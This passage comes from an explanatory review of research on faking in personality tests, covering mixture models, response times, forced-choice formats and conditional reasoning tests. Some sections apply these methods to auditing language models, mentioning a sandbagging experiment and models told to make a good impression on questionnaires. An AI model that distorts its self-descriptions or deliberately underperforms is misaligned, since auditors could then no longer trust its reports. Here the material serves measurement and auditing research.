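and the probability of choosing it is exp(vₖ) divided by the sum of exp(v) over all seven categories. Here θ is the trait, η is the person's level of faking, and dₖ is the desirability of category k for the job in question, based on how many raters picked that category as the best answer. The slopes a and f set how strongly the trait and faking affect the item, and cₖ allows some categories to be more popular than others.

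On most personality items, higher categories are more desirable. If desirability rises in equal steps, so that dₖ = k, the first two terms become k(aθ + fη), and the answers depend only on the sum aθ + fη. If a test measures a single trait using only such items, no amount of data can separate the trait from faking.

Faked answers are easier to separate from honest ones when an item's most desirable answer is not at the top of the scale. For a bank apprenticeship, raters thought the middle of the scale was the best answer to "I prefer to develop new ideas rather than stick to the tried and tested". A faker will move towards the middle, while someone who really loves new ideas will move towards the top.

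Seitz and colleagues reworded items from a Big Five questionnaire to create more of this variety. They then had 1,070 people answer twice, in random order, once honestly and once as applicants for a leadership job. The 10% who best matched the advertised profile received double pay. Adding the faking dimension brought the applicant scores closer to the same people's honest scores in 22 of 25 comparisons, and 19 of those improvements were statistically significant.

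The correction helped most when higher answers were more desirable on all the items. When higher answers were desirable on some items and undesirable on others, much of the distortion cancelled out without any correction. But the scales reworded to create this mix no longer measured quite the same traits. The correlation with the original conscientiousness scale fell from 0.97 for the most conventional set to 0.63 for the least conventional.

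*What if applicants fake their responses* (Seitz et al., 2025) found correlations of 0.52 to 0.81 between the Big Five traits among real applicants for bank apprenticeships, compared with 0.17 to 0.43 in ordinary research. Faking inflates these correlations because it raises scores on all the desirable traits together. Including a faking dimension in the model reduced the correlations, as expected if that dimension captures faking.

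The model measures faking only relative to the other people in the sample, so η = 0 means an average amount of faking. If all the applicants exaggerated equally, the category popularities cₖ would absorb the distortion and nobody would stand out. The model also uses one set of desirability ratings for everyone, although people disagree about what employers want. Simulations in *When perceptions of social desirability differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) suggest that this is a modest problem. Random disagreement did no harm, and the trait estimates became slightly worse only when large groups had systematically different views.

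### Honest, faking or both

The nominal response model assumes that everyone's answers reflect both their traits and some faking. Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser turned it into a mixture model with three classes of people, based on the three groups in the think-aloud experiment. Answers depend only on traits in the trait-only class, only on faking in the faking-only class, and on both in the mixed class.

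They fitted this model to nearly 7,000 applicants for bank apprenticeships, police traineeships and insurance jobs. In each of the three samples, about half (47 to 57%) were in the mixed class, 27 to 44% were in the trait-only class and 9 to 16% were in the faking-only class. Applicants with higher scores on integrity and intelligence tests were more likely to be in the trait-only class. More intelligent applicants may fake less, or they may fake in a way that looks more like honest answering.

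In simulations that followed its assumptions, the model put 97 to 98% of people in the right class. In a harder test on real answers, Seitz applied the model separately to the honest and applicant answers of the 1,070 people in the 2024 experiment.

| Class | Answering honestly | Answering as applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 79.2% | 39.8% |
| Mixed | 18.4% | 57.1% |
| Faking only | 2.4% | 3.1% |

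Because the same people gave both sets of answers, differences between people can't explain the change. The mixed class is clearly related to faking. The faking-only class barely grew, perhaps because the instructions asked even the "applicants" to draw on their real attitudes.

However, when people had been asked to be honest and had no reason to exaggerate, the model still placed 21% of them in one of the two faking classes. Some of them may have flattered themselves anyway, but an employer who treated this classification as proof of faking could misjudge one in five honest applicants.

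### Response times

People who fake might answer more slowly, because they have to work out what the employer wants, or faster, because they don't have to think about themselves. Individual studies have found both. In a meta-analysis of experiments, response times differed by d = 0.20 between honest answering and faking good, and by d = 0.39 between honest answering and faking bad (trying to look worse than one is). These differences are too small to identify individual fakers. If response times followed a normal curve, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would catch about 14% of those faking good.

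Response times may be more useful when combined with the answers. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) extended the three-class model so that a person can change strategy between items, and used the time spent on each item as an additional clue. It applied this model to the 1,824 police applicants, who had answered 31 items on separate screens.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Median time |
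|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 48.6% | 5.86 seconds |
| Mixed | 25.9% | 6.50 seconds |
| Faking only | 25.5% | 4.74 seconds |

This pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed. People who recall an honest answer and then improve it take longer, while those who go straight to the desirable answer are faster. But Seitz and Ulitzsch built part of this result into the model by requiring mixed answers to take longer than trait-only ones. They didn't restrict faking-only answers in this way, so the finding that these are about a second faster is better evidence.

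About a third of the applicants (614) were in the trait-only class on every item, but only 17 were in the faking-only class on every item. The rest switched classes at least once. People may fake only the items that seem to matter for the job, or exaggerate only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest.

The estimated amount of faking depends heavily on whether the model allows such switching. When Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser assigned each of the same police applicants to a single class, only 9% were in the faking-only class. Under the later model, which allows switching, an estimated quarter of all answers were faking-only. Simulations suggest that if people switch, a model with fixed classes greatly underestimates pure faking and overestimates the mixed class.

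The drawback of this flexibility is that a single answer and its response time contain very little information. In the simulations, the model classified 63.3% of answers correctly, or 58.5% without the response times. Nearly half of all answers are trait-only, so putting every answer in that class would be correct about half the time. Seitz and Ulitzsch recommend looking for general trends across a person's answers or an item's respondents, and treating single classifications with caution.

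### How much the corrections help

Seitz compared several methods on 60 items from the 2024 experiment. The table shows how closely scores from the applicant condition matched the same people's honest scores, averaged across the Big Five.

| Method | Correlation with honest scores |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.588 |
| Faking dimension | 0.608 |
| Three classes of people | 0.617 |
| Three classes of answers, with response times | 0.589 |
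| General factor | 0.496 |
| Subtracting extreme answers | 0.475 |
| Intermittent faking model | 0.395 |

The best correction improved the correlation only from 0.588 to 0.617. Seitz attributes the small gain partly to the experiment, in which faking had a fairly weak influence and fakers already shifted their answers in different directions on many items. The gain could be larger on a conventional test with real applicants, but the honest scores needed to check it are usually missing in that setting.

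Three of the methods did worse than leaving the scores alone. The general factor model treats whatever all the items have in common as faking. Since the Big Five traits are also correlated among honest people, this correction removes some real personality differences. Subtracting a person's number of extreme answers does too, because some people give extreme answers honestly.

*Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments* (Brown and Böckenholt, 2022) introduced the intermittent faking model, which treats answers as mixtures of a "real" and an "ideal" response. The model classified 71% of the answers as faked, which left little information about people's traits. Its developers had demonstrated it on total scale scores, so it may not suit individual items.

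Seitz and Ulitzsch leave it to future research to test whether corrected scores predict job performance better, which is the more important question for employers. Their model also took about 12 hours to fit to one simulated data set of 500 people, but once a test publisher has fitted it to a large sample, scoring a new applicant would take only seconds.

### What data language models would have to provide

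Researchers would need many language models to fit a mixture model to their answers. Frick's simulations used 500 respondents and the studies of real applicants used thousands, while the safety-benchmark study in the previous section had 192 language models. Running one language model hundreds of times would produce more answers, but any classes found in them would describe how that model's behaviour varies between prompts or occasions, and wouldn't separate honest models from dishonest ones.

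Researchers would also need a definition of faking. They could follow Frick and collect each model's answers to the same items in a low-stakes and a high-stakes setting, though a language model may not have a low-stakes setting. They could follow Seitz and colleagues and have raters judge how desirable each answer would look to the people running the test. These ratings would have to be specific to the situation, since the models in Popa and colleagues' experiment presented darker traits for one job and milder traits for another.

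Response times would be harder to replace. The time a chatbot takes depends partly on the hardware and the number of other users. The length of its written reasoning might be a better measure, but a difficult question can also make the reasoning longer.

The sandbagging experiment on HarmBench would be a good first test for a mixture model. In its targeted and triggered runs, the instruction to be cautious applied to only some requests, and the researchers know which ones. They could fit the model without this information and then count how many answers it classified correctly, a check that is impossible with real job applicants.

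## Do forced-choice questions prevent faking?

Forced-choice questions reduce faking but don't prevent it. They make people choose between statements that look equally good instead of rating each one on its own. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) found that faking raises scores by 0.41 standard deviations on forced-choice tests and by 0.75 on matching rating scales. The benefit is smaller for traits that the situation obviously calls for, and in two experiments faking disturbed the ranking of respondents as much on forced-choice tests as on rating scales. Language models told to look good also changed their scores much less on forced-choice questions, but the test they took may not have been able to measure the full change.

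### A block with no best answer

Forced-choice tests are meant to make faking harder, whereas validity scales, person-fit statistics and mixture models are used to look for faking after people have answered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* collected ratings of how desirable different statements are for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). The block below uses three of those statements and shows their ratings.

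| Statement | Trait | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| I get chores done right away | Conscientiousness | 8.07 |
| I make friends easily | Extraversion | 8.07 |
| I have a good word for everyone | Agreeableness | 8.08 |

On a rating scale, an applicant could strongly agree with all three. Here the applicant has to rank them from most to least accurate, and every ranking puts one good quality last. If no ranking looks better than the others, people who want to make a good impression have no reason to prefer an inaccurate one. Some tests ask for a full ranking like this, while others ask people to pick one statement or to say which is most and which is least like them.

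Blocks can also consist of unflattering statements. In *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020) used a block that combined "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". In a second version of the questionnaire, they replaced "I am a loner" with "I warm up to others quickly". A faker can see at once which statement to put first there, so a forced choice offers little protection unless the statements are similarly desirable.

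Even a matched block has a best answer once the applicant thinks about the job. Someone applying to sell cars would probably put making friends first, and someone applying to keep a firm's accounts would put the chores first.

### Why simple scoring fails

Suppose a test has ten blocks of three statements, with six statements for each of the Big Five traits. The obvious way to score it is to give two points to the statement a person ranks first, one to the second and none to the third. Each block is worth three points, so everyone's five trait scores add up to 30, and nobody can score high on every trait or low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they measure a person's traits relative to each other, not to other people's.

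Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness and two above average on the other four traits. Ben is average on conscientiousness and one standard deviation below average on the rest. Ana will tend to rank the conscientiousness statements last, because they describe her less well than the others do, and Ben will tend to rank them first. Ben therefore gets the higher conscientiousness score, although Ana is more conscientious.

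The fixed total also distorts correlations. If five scales have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r with each other, the variance of their total is

5σ² + 20σ²r = 0

because the total never changes. The average correlation must therefore be −0.25, whatever the people are like. Correlations with job performance have to add up to zero for the same reason. If conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.20 with performance, the other four scales must average −0.05, even if none of those traits does any harm at work.

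Test developers can loosen the constraint so that people's totals differ, for example by including some negative statements and reverse-scoring them. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, call such scores quasi-ipsative. They reserve "normative" for forced-choice tests in which all the statements in a block measure the same trait, a design that avoids the problem altogether.

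### The statement with the higher utility wins

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a more general solution in 2011, the Thurstonian IRT model. It assumes that each statement in a block has a utility for the person reading it, which here means how well the statement seems to fit at that moment:

u = μ + λη + ε

The parameter μ is the statement's general appeal, η is the person's level of the trait it measures (θ in the earlier IRT formulas), λ is how strongly the statement depends on that trait, and ε is a random error with variance ψ². Of two statements, the person prefers the one with the larger utility. If statement 1 measures trait A and statement 2 measures trait B, the probability of preferring statement 1 is

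P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η_A − λ₂η_B) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ranking of three statements gives three such comparisons (first against second, first against third, second against third), and the model finds the trait levels that make all of a person's choices most likely.

Suppose the statements about chores and friends have the same μ, and each has a λ of 1 and an error variance of 0.5. The formula then reduces to P = Φ(η_A − η_B). A person one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness and average on extraversion will choose the chores 84% of the time. But someone one standard deviation above average on both traits will choose them 50% of the time, and so will someone one standard deviation below average on both. A pair like this measures only the difference between the two traits, which is the same weakness ipsative scores have.

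The model can recover a person's overall level only from statements that differ in λ. If the statement about chores had a λ of 1.5 and the one about friends a λ of 0.5, the person who is high on both traits would choose the chores statement 84% of the time, and the person who is low on both would choose it 16% of the time. Statements whose λs have opposite signs work even better. When "I make friends easily" is paired with "I don't see things through", which has a λ of −1 for conscientiousness, the person who is high on both traits chooses the friends statement 98% of the time, and the person who is low on both chooses it 2% of the time.

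It isn't settled how much the model helps in practice. Martínez and Salgado cite one study in which it predicted outcomes slightly better than simple scoring and two in which it predicted them worse.

### Matching against mixed keying

The pair that best measures a person's overall level is also very easy to fake. "Make friends easily" has a desirability of 8.07 and "don't see things through" has 1.52, so any sensible applicant would choose the first. A block has mixed keying if it combines statements that count towards a trait with statements that count against one. Mixed keying improves measurement, but matching statements for desirability tends to rule it out. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling argued in 2019 that developers can match only equally keyed statements, because fakers will spot the positive ones in a mixed block.

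Wetzel and colleagues reply that nobody had tested this claim, and that 19 of their 20 blocks combine positive and negative statements of similar desirability. One block groups "I stay in the background" with "I tend to be very particular about things" and "I have a vivid imagination". When answering honestly, a third of the participants ranked staying in the background first, but this doesn't show that a faker would find the statement equally attractive.

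Some blocks are also mixed-keyed only because of which end of a trait is scored. "I am a loner" counts against extraversion and "I dislike myself" counts towards neuroticism, so a block with both is formally mixed. But both statements are unflattering, and if the developers scored emotional stability instead of neuroticism, both would be negatively keyed. The block would again reveal only differences between traits. A block can measure whether someone is high or low on all the desirable traits at once only if its statements point in opposite directions on those traits and still look equally good. Neutral statements like the one about staying in the background come closest to this.

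Finding statements that look equally good is difficult. Wetzel and colleagues had 33 psychology students rate how well each statement fitted society's norms and expectations. Some other developers use the average answer people give to a statement on a rating scale, but this partly measures how common the behaviour is. In both methods, people rate statements one at a time, but a small difference in appeal may become noticeable only when the statements appear side by side.

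Desirability also depends on the purpose of the test. Wetzel and colleagues describe an experiment by Converse and others (2010), who built several forced-choice tests from different sets of desirability ratings and had people fake an application to become a police officer. The test based on general desirability was the easiest to fake. Those based on ratings for job applicants in general, or for estate agents, were about as hard to fake as the one based on ratings for police officers. An employer may therefore need ratings made with hiring in mind, but perhaps not a new set for every job.

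### How far scores rise

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, including simulated ones. On average, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher in the high-stakes settings. Tests with matched statements were consistently harder to fake, and inflation was larger for traits highly relevant to the job.

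Martínez and Salgado argue that one study, with over 120,000 people, largely determined this result. It compared applicants to the US Army with a supposedly honest group. But the honest group took the personality test alongside measures that counted towards selection, and nobody told them that the personality test was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress the army, the small gap between them is weak evidence that the format prevents faking. Martínez and Salgado also object that Cao and Drasgow misclassified some tests and counted people twice if they had answered both honestly and as fakers.

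Their own meta-analysis covers 82 samples with 106,266 people. The table shows average effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means a shift in the desirable direction. The laboratory columns compare groups who answered honestly with separate groups who were told to fake. The figures for rating scales come from earlier meta-analyses.

| Trait | Lab: rating scale | Lab: ipsative | Lab: quasi-ipsative | Applicants: rating scale | Applicants: ipsative | Applicants: quasi-ipsative |
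|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | −0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Faking raises most scores much less on forced-choice tests than on rating scales, both in the laboratory and among applicants. The exception is conscientiousness, the trait employers most often want. Applicants raise their scores for it by 0.35 on quasi-ipsative tests, almost exactly as much as on rating scales. Martínez and Salgado nevertheless recommend quasi-ipsative tests as the most resistant to faking, especially for conscientiousness. They rely on experiments that tested the same people twice, where the effect, corrected for measurement error, was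 0.49 for quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 for ipsative ones. But the ipsative figure comes from only 366 people, and among applicants the effect is larger on quasi-ipsative tests than on ipsative ones.

The table also shows why averaging across traits makes forced-choice tests look harder to fake than they are. When scores have a fixed total, a rise on one trait forces a fall on another, so the average change in points is zero however much people fake. Quasi-ipsative scores are only partly constrained this way, but the five effects for applicants still average only 0.03. That average hides the rise in conscientiousness and a fall of 0.21 in openness. Cao and Drasgow's overall figure of 0.06 may be low partly for the same reason.

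Comparing columns is risky too, because the rating-scale studies used different tests and different people. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues dealt with this by including only studies that gave matched versions of a test in both formats. They estimated inflation of 0.41 for forced choice and 0.75 for rating scales, a reduction of about 45%. For traits that were desirable in the context of the test, the estimates were 0.61 and 0.99, a reduction of 38%. This is the fairest comparison of the three meta-analyses, and it shows that forced-choice tests are clearly harder to fake than rating scales but still allow considerable faking.

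### Averages and rankings

An employer chooses between individuals, so a stable average isn't enough. If half of a group's scores rise by one standard deviation and the other half fall by one, the average stays the same, but the ranking changes drastically.

*Forced-choice assessments of personality for selection* (Heggestad, Morrison and colleagues, 2006) examined how faking affects both average scores and how people rank. According to Wetzel and colleagues' summary, faking moved the averages less on a forced-choice test than on a rating scale for every trait except conscientiousness. But people's honest and faked rankings agreed no better on the forced-choice test than on the rating scale.

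Wetzel and colleagues found the same contrast in the experiment that supplied Frick's data. Frick analysed the two groups that answered in blocks. One group had fully matched blocks, and the other had partly matched blocks, seven of which contained an especially attractive statement. A third group rated the same statements one at a time. All 1,867 people in the three groups pretended to apply for a master's programme that wanted people high on all the desirable traits. The table shows how far the averages moved in the desirable direction.

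| Trait | Matched blocks | Partly matched blocks | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Matching clearly helps. Changing just seven of the 60 statements raised the effect on agreeableness from nothing to 0.58, although the matched version also measured agreeableness less well than any other trait.

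The experiment gives no sign that forced choice protects the ranking of test-takers. Honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.36 with matched blocks, 0.14 to 0.23 with partly matched blocks and 0.19 to 0.31 on the rating scale. At a correlation of 0.3, about 22% of the people in the top tenth when faking would also be in the top tenth when honest, compared with 10% by chance. Forced-choice scores were somewhat less reliable to begin with, which lowers their correlations a little, but far too little to explain figures this low. Everyone was faking on instruction, so the ranking of real applicants should hold up better.

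Wetzel and colleagues also had experts fill in the questionnaire to match the desired profile as closely as possible. For conscientiousness, the experts scored 3.06 standard deviations above the honest average on the rating scale, but only 0.74 above on the matched blocks. Participants achieved 53% of the possible gain on the rating scale and 64% on the blocks. They were therefore no worse at faking the forced-choice version, but they had less to gain from it because they had to improve all five traits at once and rank one item last in every block.

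### Faking only what the job needs

Most jobs don't demand all five traits equally. In the ten-block example, an applicant who only wants a high score on conscientiousness can rank its statement first every time and get the maximum of 12 points, just as on a rating scale. The applicant's other scores will be lower, but the employer may not look at them.

Huber and colleagues found signs of this strategy in an experiment with online workers. They compared a forced-choice test, with 100 pairs of statements covering 15 fairly narrow traits, to rating scales for the same traits. Instructions to fake raised scores by an average of 0.81 standard deviations on the rating scales and 0.28 on the forced-choice test. But the forced-choice gains varied more across traits, as these examples from the more strictly matched version show.

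| Narrow trait | Rating scale | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ambition | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Drive | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Assertiveness | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Sensitivity | 0.52 | −0.21 |

Participants apparently accepted looking somewhat less sensitive in order to look more cooperative and ambitious. Cooperativeness and sensitivity are both parts of agreeableness, so a test that reported only agreeableness would show a modest rise of about 0.3 and obscure most of the change in these two traits. Huber and colleagues suggest that employers could select on traits that predict performance but don't appeal to fakers, or add appealing traits to the test as unscored decoys.

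Stricter matching made almost no difference in this test. On a desirability scale from 0 to 1, one version paired statements no more than 0.10 apart and the other no more than 0.20 apart. Average inflation was 0.27 with the stricter rule and 0.28 with the looser one. Perhaps the looser rule was already strict enough. Once two statements look about equally good in general, a faker may choose the one that better suits the job, and closer matching on general desirability can't prevent that.

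Huber and colleagues also tried a more realistic motive, a chance of a $10 bonus for people with traits that employers want. The bonus raised rating-scale scores by only 0.13 and forced-choice scores by 0.04 to 0.08. The difference between formats was no longer statistically significant, but a format that prevents faking can't show much benefit when people hardly fake.

### Do forced-choice scores predict better?

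If forced choice reduces faking, its scores should lose less predictive power when people fake. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues found that the two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, but forced-choice scores were more valid in faking contexts.

Two of the larger experiments found no such advantage. Wetzel and colleagues correlated the five traits with outcomes such as life satisfaction, exercise, parties attended and punctuality. Under honest instructions, the correlations that experts had expected averaged 0.19 for matched blocks, 0.26 for partly matched blocks and 0.22 for the rating scale. When people faked, all three averages fell to about 0.10. That was no higher than the average for traits and outcomes that the experts had not expected to be related, so faked scores had little real predictive value in any format.

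In Huber and colleagues' experiment, honest scores correlated at 0.15 with the outcomes in both formats. Faked scores correlated at 0.15 on the rating scales, 0.14 on the strictly matched forced-choice test and 0.09 on the other. But faking changed what the rating scales measured. A general tendency to score well on everything accounted for 36% of the variation in honest ratings and 61% in faked ones. On the forced-choice tests, it accounted for at most 22%. When the researchers removed this tendency from the scores, the correlation for faked ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.01, and those for the forced-choice tests fell to 0.05 and 0.07.

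These last figures may explain why the results differ. Forced choice seems to preserve a little more information about particular traits, but it also suppresses the general factor, which can predict outcomes too. Which format predicts better would then depend on the outcome. Many of Huber and colleagues' outcomes were flattering self-reports, which favour the general factor. In a 2005 experiment by Christiansen and others, cited by Wetzel and colleagues, the outcome was supervisors' ratings. Faked forced-choice scores correlated moderately with those ratings, while faked rating-scale scores didn't correlate with them at all. The pooled result is the better guide for an employer, but it won't necessarily hold for every test.

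Forced choice could also reward intelligence, since a faker has to work out which of several good statements the employer prefers. Vasilopoulos and others found in 2006 that forced-choice scores were related to cognitive ability when people faked but not when they were honest. Wetzel and colleagues found no relationship for matched blocks (−0.04) and small ones for partly matched blocks (0.11) and the rating scale (0.09). However, many of the people who took their intelligence test were psychology students. German universities select these students by their high school grades, so the narrow range of ability may have hidden a stronger relationship.

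### Nine language models and 50 invented people

A language model can read a job description and compare statements as easily as it can rate them. GPT-4 had already faked better than most students in Phillips and Robie's study. In December 2025, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji tested whether carefully matching the statements would still limit how much models can distort their scores.

The researchers started with 98 statements from a public Big Five questionnaire. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times. To check that such ratings reflect human opinion, the researchers also had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with each trait appearing 12 times. It kept the largest difference in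 desirability within any pair as small as possible, at 0.18 points on the nine-point scale. For example, it paired "Treat all people equally" with "Complete tasks successfully", both rated 9.00, and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03.

The respondents were three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 invented personas. The researchers drew the personas' Big Five traits at random, with the correlations found among real people, and turned the numbers into descriptions with words such as "extremely" or "a bit". Each persona answered the 60 statements on a seven-point rating scale and the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Each persona answered everything twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions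 to make a really good impression.

The researchers scored the pairs with a version of the Thurstonian model for graded answers, and the ratings with a standard IRT model. For each language model and trait, they divided the average change between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the changes across personas. With nine models and five traits, this gave 45 effects per format. All 45 were significant and in the desirable direction on the rating scale, but only four were significant on the forced-choice pairs.

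That is a large difference, but the other 41 effects weren't necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a correction for so many comparisons, an effect had to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues regard anything above 0.2 as more than negligible, and they note that some models still distorted their scores noticeably. The effects are also hard to compare with those for people because the divisor isn't the usual one. If honest and faked scores correlate at 0.9, for example, this measure is more than twice as large as an ordinary d.

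However, when the personas answered honestly, rating-scale scores often correlated more strongly than forced-choice scores with the traits the researchers had assigned. Most of the forced-choice correlations were still at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison was somewhat unfair to forced choice, since 60 ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues conclude that rating scales may be preferable when a model has no incentive to distort its answers, and matched pairs when it may answer in ways that make it look good.

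### What the matched pairs can't register

The list of pairs suggests another explanation for part of the improvement. The optimisation program required at least 40% of the pairs to have mixed keying, and 12 of the 30 do, but all 12 involve neuroticism. For example, "Dislike myself", which counts towards neuroticism, is paired with "Cut others to pieces", which counts against agreeableness. If the researchers had scored emotional stability instead, none of the 30 pairs would have mixed keying, because in every pair both statements describe someone with more of the desirable traits or both describe someone with less.

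As the example of chores and friends showed, such pairs mostly measure differences between traits. If a model told to look good raises all five of a persona's traits equally in the desirable direction, the appeal of both statements in a pair changes together, and the model's choice hardly changes. Only differences in λ between the statements would reveal the shift. An instruction to make a really good impression encourages this kind of general improvement, so the small forced-choice effects could mean either that the models distorted their answers little or that the test could barely detect the distortion.

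The recovery of the assigned traits doesn't show that the test measures their overall level. Given the correlations between the personas' traits, a test that perfectly measured the differences between traits, but nothing about their overall level, would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned values, well above the 0.50 that Okada and colleagues accept.

Researchers could check this by adding a few personas, some high on every desirable trait and others low on every one, and telling them all to answer honestly. If the two groups' forced-choice scores don't differ, the format can't detect general self-flattery either. That would matter little for some purposes, since the test could still show whether a model presents a character as more diligent than sociable. But it would be a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model describes itself as better than it is.

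A specific role would also be a harder test of the forced-choice format than a general request to look good. The models in Popa and colleagues' experiment presented different traits for different jobs, and Huber and colleagues' participants still raised their scores on traits that seemed relevant to work. A model applying for an accounting job could choose the conscientious statement in every pair that has one. That would change the differences between traits, so it would affect the scores from the matched pairs.

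### A character's traits and a model's own

The personas gave Okada and colleagues a known right answer, which studies of real applicants lack, but it was the right answer for an invented person. Each prompt told the model that it was the respondent, described a character and asked for the answers that character would give. If the scores match the description, the model has understood it and the questionnaire has captured the described traits. A model can produce matching scores by turning "You are extremely disorganised" into the corresponding choices, however organised its own work is.

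In the honest condition, then, the model answers honestly only as its assigned persona, and in the faking condition it portrays that persona trying to impress. Neither condition shows how the model would answer without a persona, or whether it would distort its answers without being told to. Okada and colleagues therefore treat the scores as tendencies to respond in a certain way to standard prompts, not as evidence of inner dispositions. A researcher could drop the persona and still compare the model's forced-choice scores under the two instructions, but would then have no assigned traits to check either set against.

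## Can a test hide what it measures?

A test can hide what it measures only from people who don't know how it works. The main example is the conditional reasoning test, a personality test that the psychologist Lawrence James disguised as a test of logic. When researchers asked students to fake James's test for aggression, scores barely moved until the researchers explained how it worked. Psychologists disagree about how well the test predicts misconduct, with estimates of the correlation ranging from 0.10 to 0.44. The disguise may not work on language models, because their training data may already include an explanation of the test.

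### Two logical answers

People who take a forced-choice test may struggle to find the best answer, but they know they are describing themselves. A conditional reasoning test has no questions about the respondent and relies instead on a theory of how people excuse their own behaviour. According to *Conditional Reasoning* (LeBreton, 2019), people want to believe that what they do is reasonable, so someone with a strong motive to hurt others develops habits of reasoning that make hurting them look sensible. James called these habits justification mechanisms. In the theory, people don't notice them, so they couldn't report them on a questionnaire even if they wanted to. *The Development, Investigation, and Extension of the Integrative Typology of Aggression* (Bing, Davison and colleagues, 2014) reports that James used the word "conditional" because the conclusion a person finds reasonable depends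 on that person's disposition.

McNiel's 2009 thesis, *Implicit and Explicit Measures*, which James supervised, reprints a sample item from the aggression test. The respondent reads a short explanation of the rule of "an eye for an eye", under which people who are hit should hit back, and then has to choose the biggest problem with the rule from four answers.

| Answer | How it works |
|---|---|
| It tells people to turn the other cheek | Illogical, because the rule requires the opposite |
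| It applies only at certain times of year | Illogical, because the text has nothing about seasons |
| It gives people no friendly way to settle the conflict | Logical to someone who assumes that people should make peace |
| People can't strike until someone has attacked them | Logical to someone who assumes that striking is the right response |

Both logical answers describe a real drawback of the rule. The text deliberately leaves out the information that would decide between them, so respondents must make their own assumption. One such choice means little, but the test has 22 items of this kind and gives a point for each hostile answer. A score of 8 or more counts as aggressive (Wiita, Meyer and colleagues, 2020, *Not Aggressive or Just Faking It?*). Three genuine reasoning problems help hide the test's purpose, and testers discard the results of anyone who picks five or more illogical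 answers.

The hostile answers draw on six justification mechanisms, which *Development and validation of the Chinese version of the conditional reasoning test* lists under slightly different names.

| Mechanism | Typical assumption |
|---|---|
| Hostile attribution | Other people usually mean harm |
| Derogation of the target | The victim is a bad person and deserves it |
| Potency | Dealing with people is a contest, and backing down is weak |
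| Retribution | Getting even matters more than making up |
| Victimisation by powerful others | The powerful exploit people like me, so I am only defending myself |
| Social discounting | Social rules exist to hold people down |

McNiel also used an ordinary questionnaire that states such assumptions openly, for example "If someone hurts you, they deserve to be hurt in return". Any job applicant can see how to answer that. But the disguised test may not measure quite the same thing as an open one. McNiel found no reported correlation above 0.26 between it and a self-report scale of hostility. James's followers explain this by distinguishing impulsive aggression, which people can't see in themselves, from deliberate aggression, which they can. McNiel had 194 students play a frustrating video game and recorded how hard they pressed the buttons and whether they reported their results honestly.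 The disguised and open tests predicted different behaviours, as they should if this explanation is right. But the low correlation could also mean that one of the tests measures aggression badly.

Respondents may also not reason from the text at all. Krumm, Schulte and Schäpers (2025), in *Conditional Reasoning Without Reasoning?*, gave 778 people the aggression test either complete or without the premises. Removing the premises changed the scores, which supports the theory. On six of the 22 items, however, removing them did not make people choose illogical answers more often, so these items may need little reasoning. Scores from both versions also correlated about equally with self-reported aggression.

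### From 0.44 to 0.16

*A Conditional Reasoning Measure for Aggression* (James and colleagues, 2005) reported an average correlation of 0.44 across 11 studies between the test and outcomes such as theft, cheating and leaving a job, which would be remarkably high for any personality test. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* (Berry, Sackett and Tobares, 2010) pooled studies with more than twice as many participants and estimated the corresponding correlation with harmful behaviour at work at 0.16. For the version on sale to employers it was 0.10, and the correlation with job performance was 0.14.

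The difference matters to an employer. Suppose that 5% of applicants would seriously misbehave if hired, and that the employer rejects the 10% with the highest aggression scores. If the scores follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.44 with the tendency to misbehave, about 17 of every 100 rejected applicants would have misbehaved. With a correlation of 0.16, the figure falls to about 8, and with 0.10 to about 7, which is only slightly better than the 5 expected from rejecting applicants at random.

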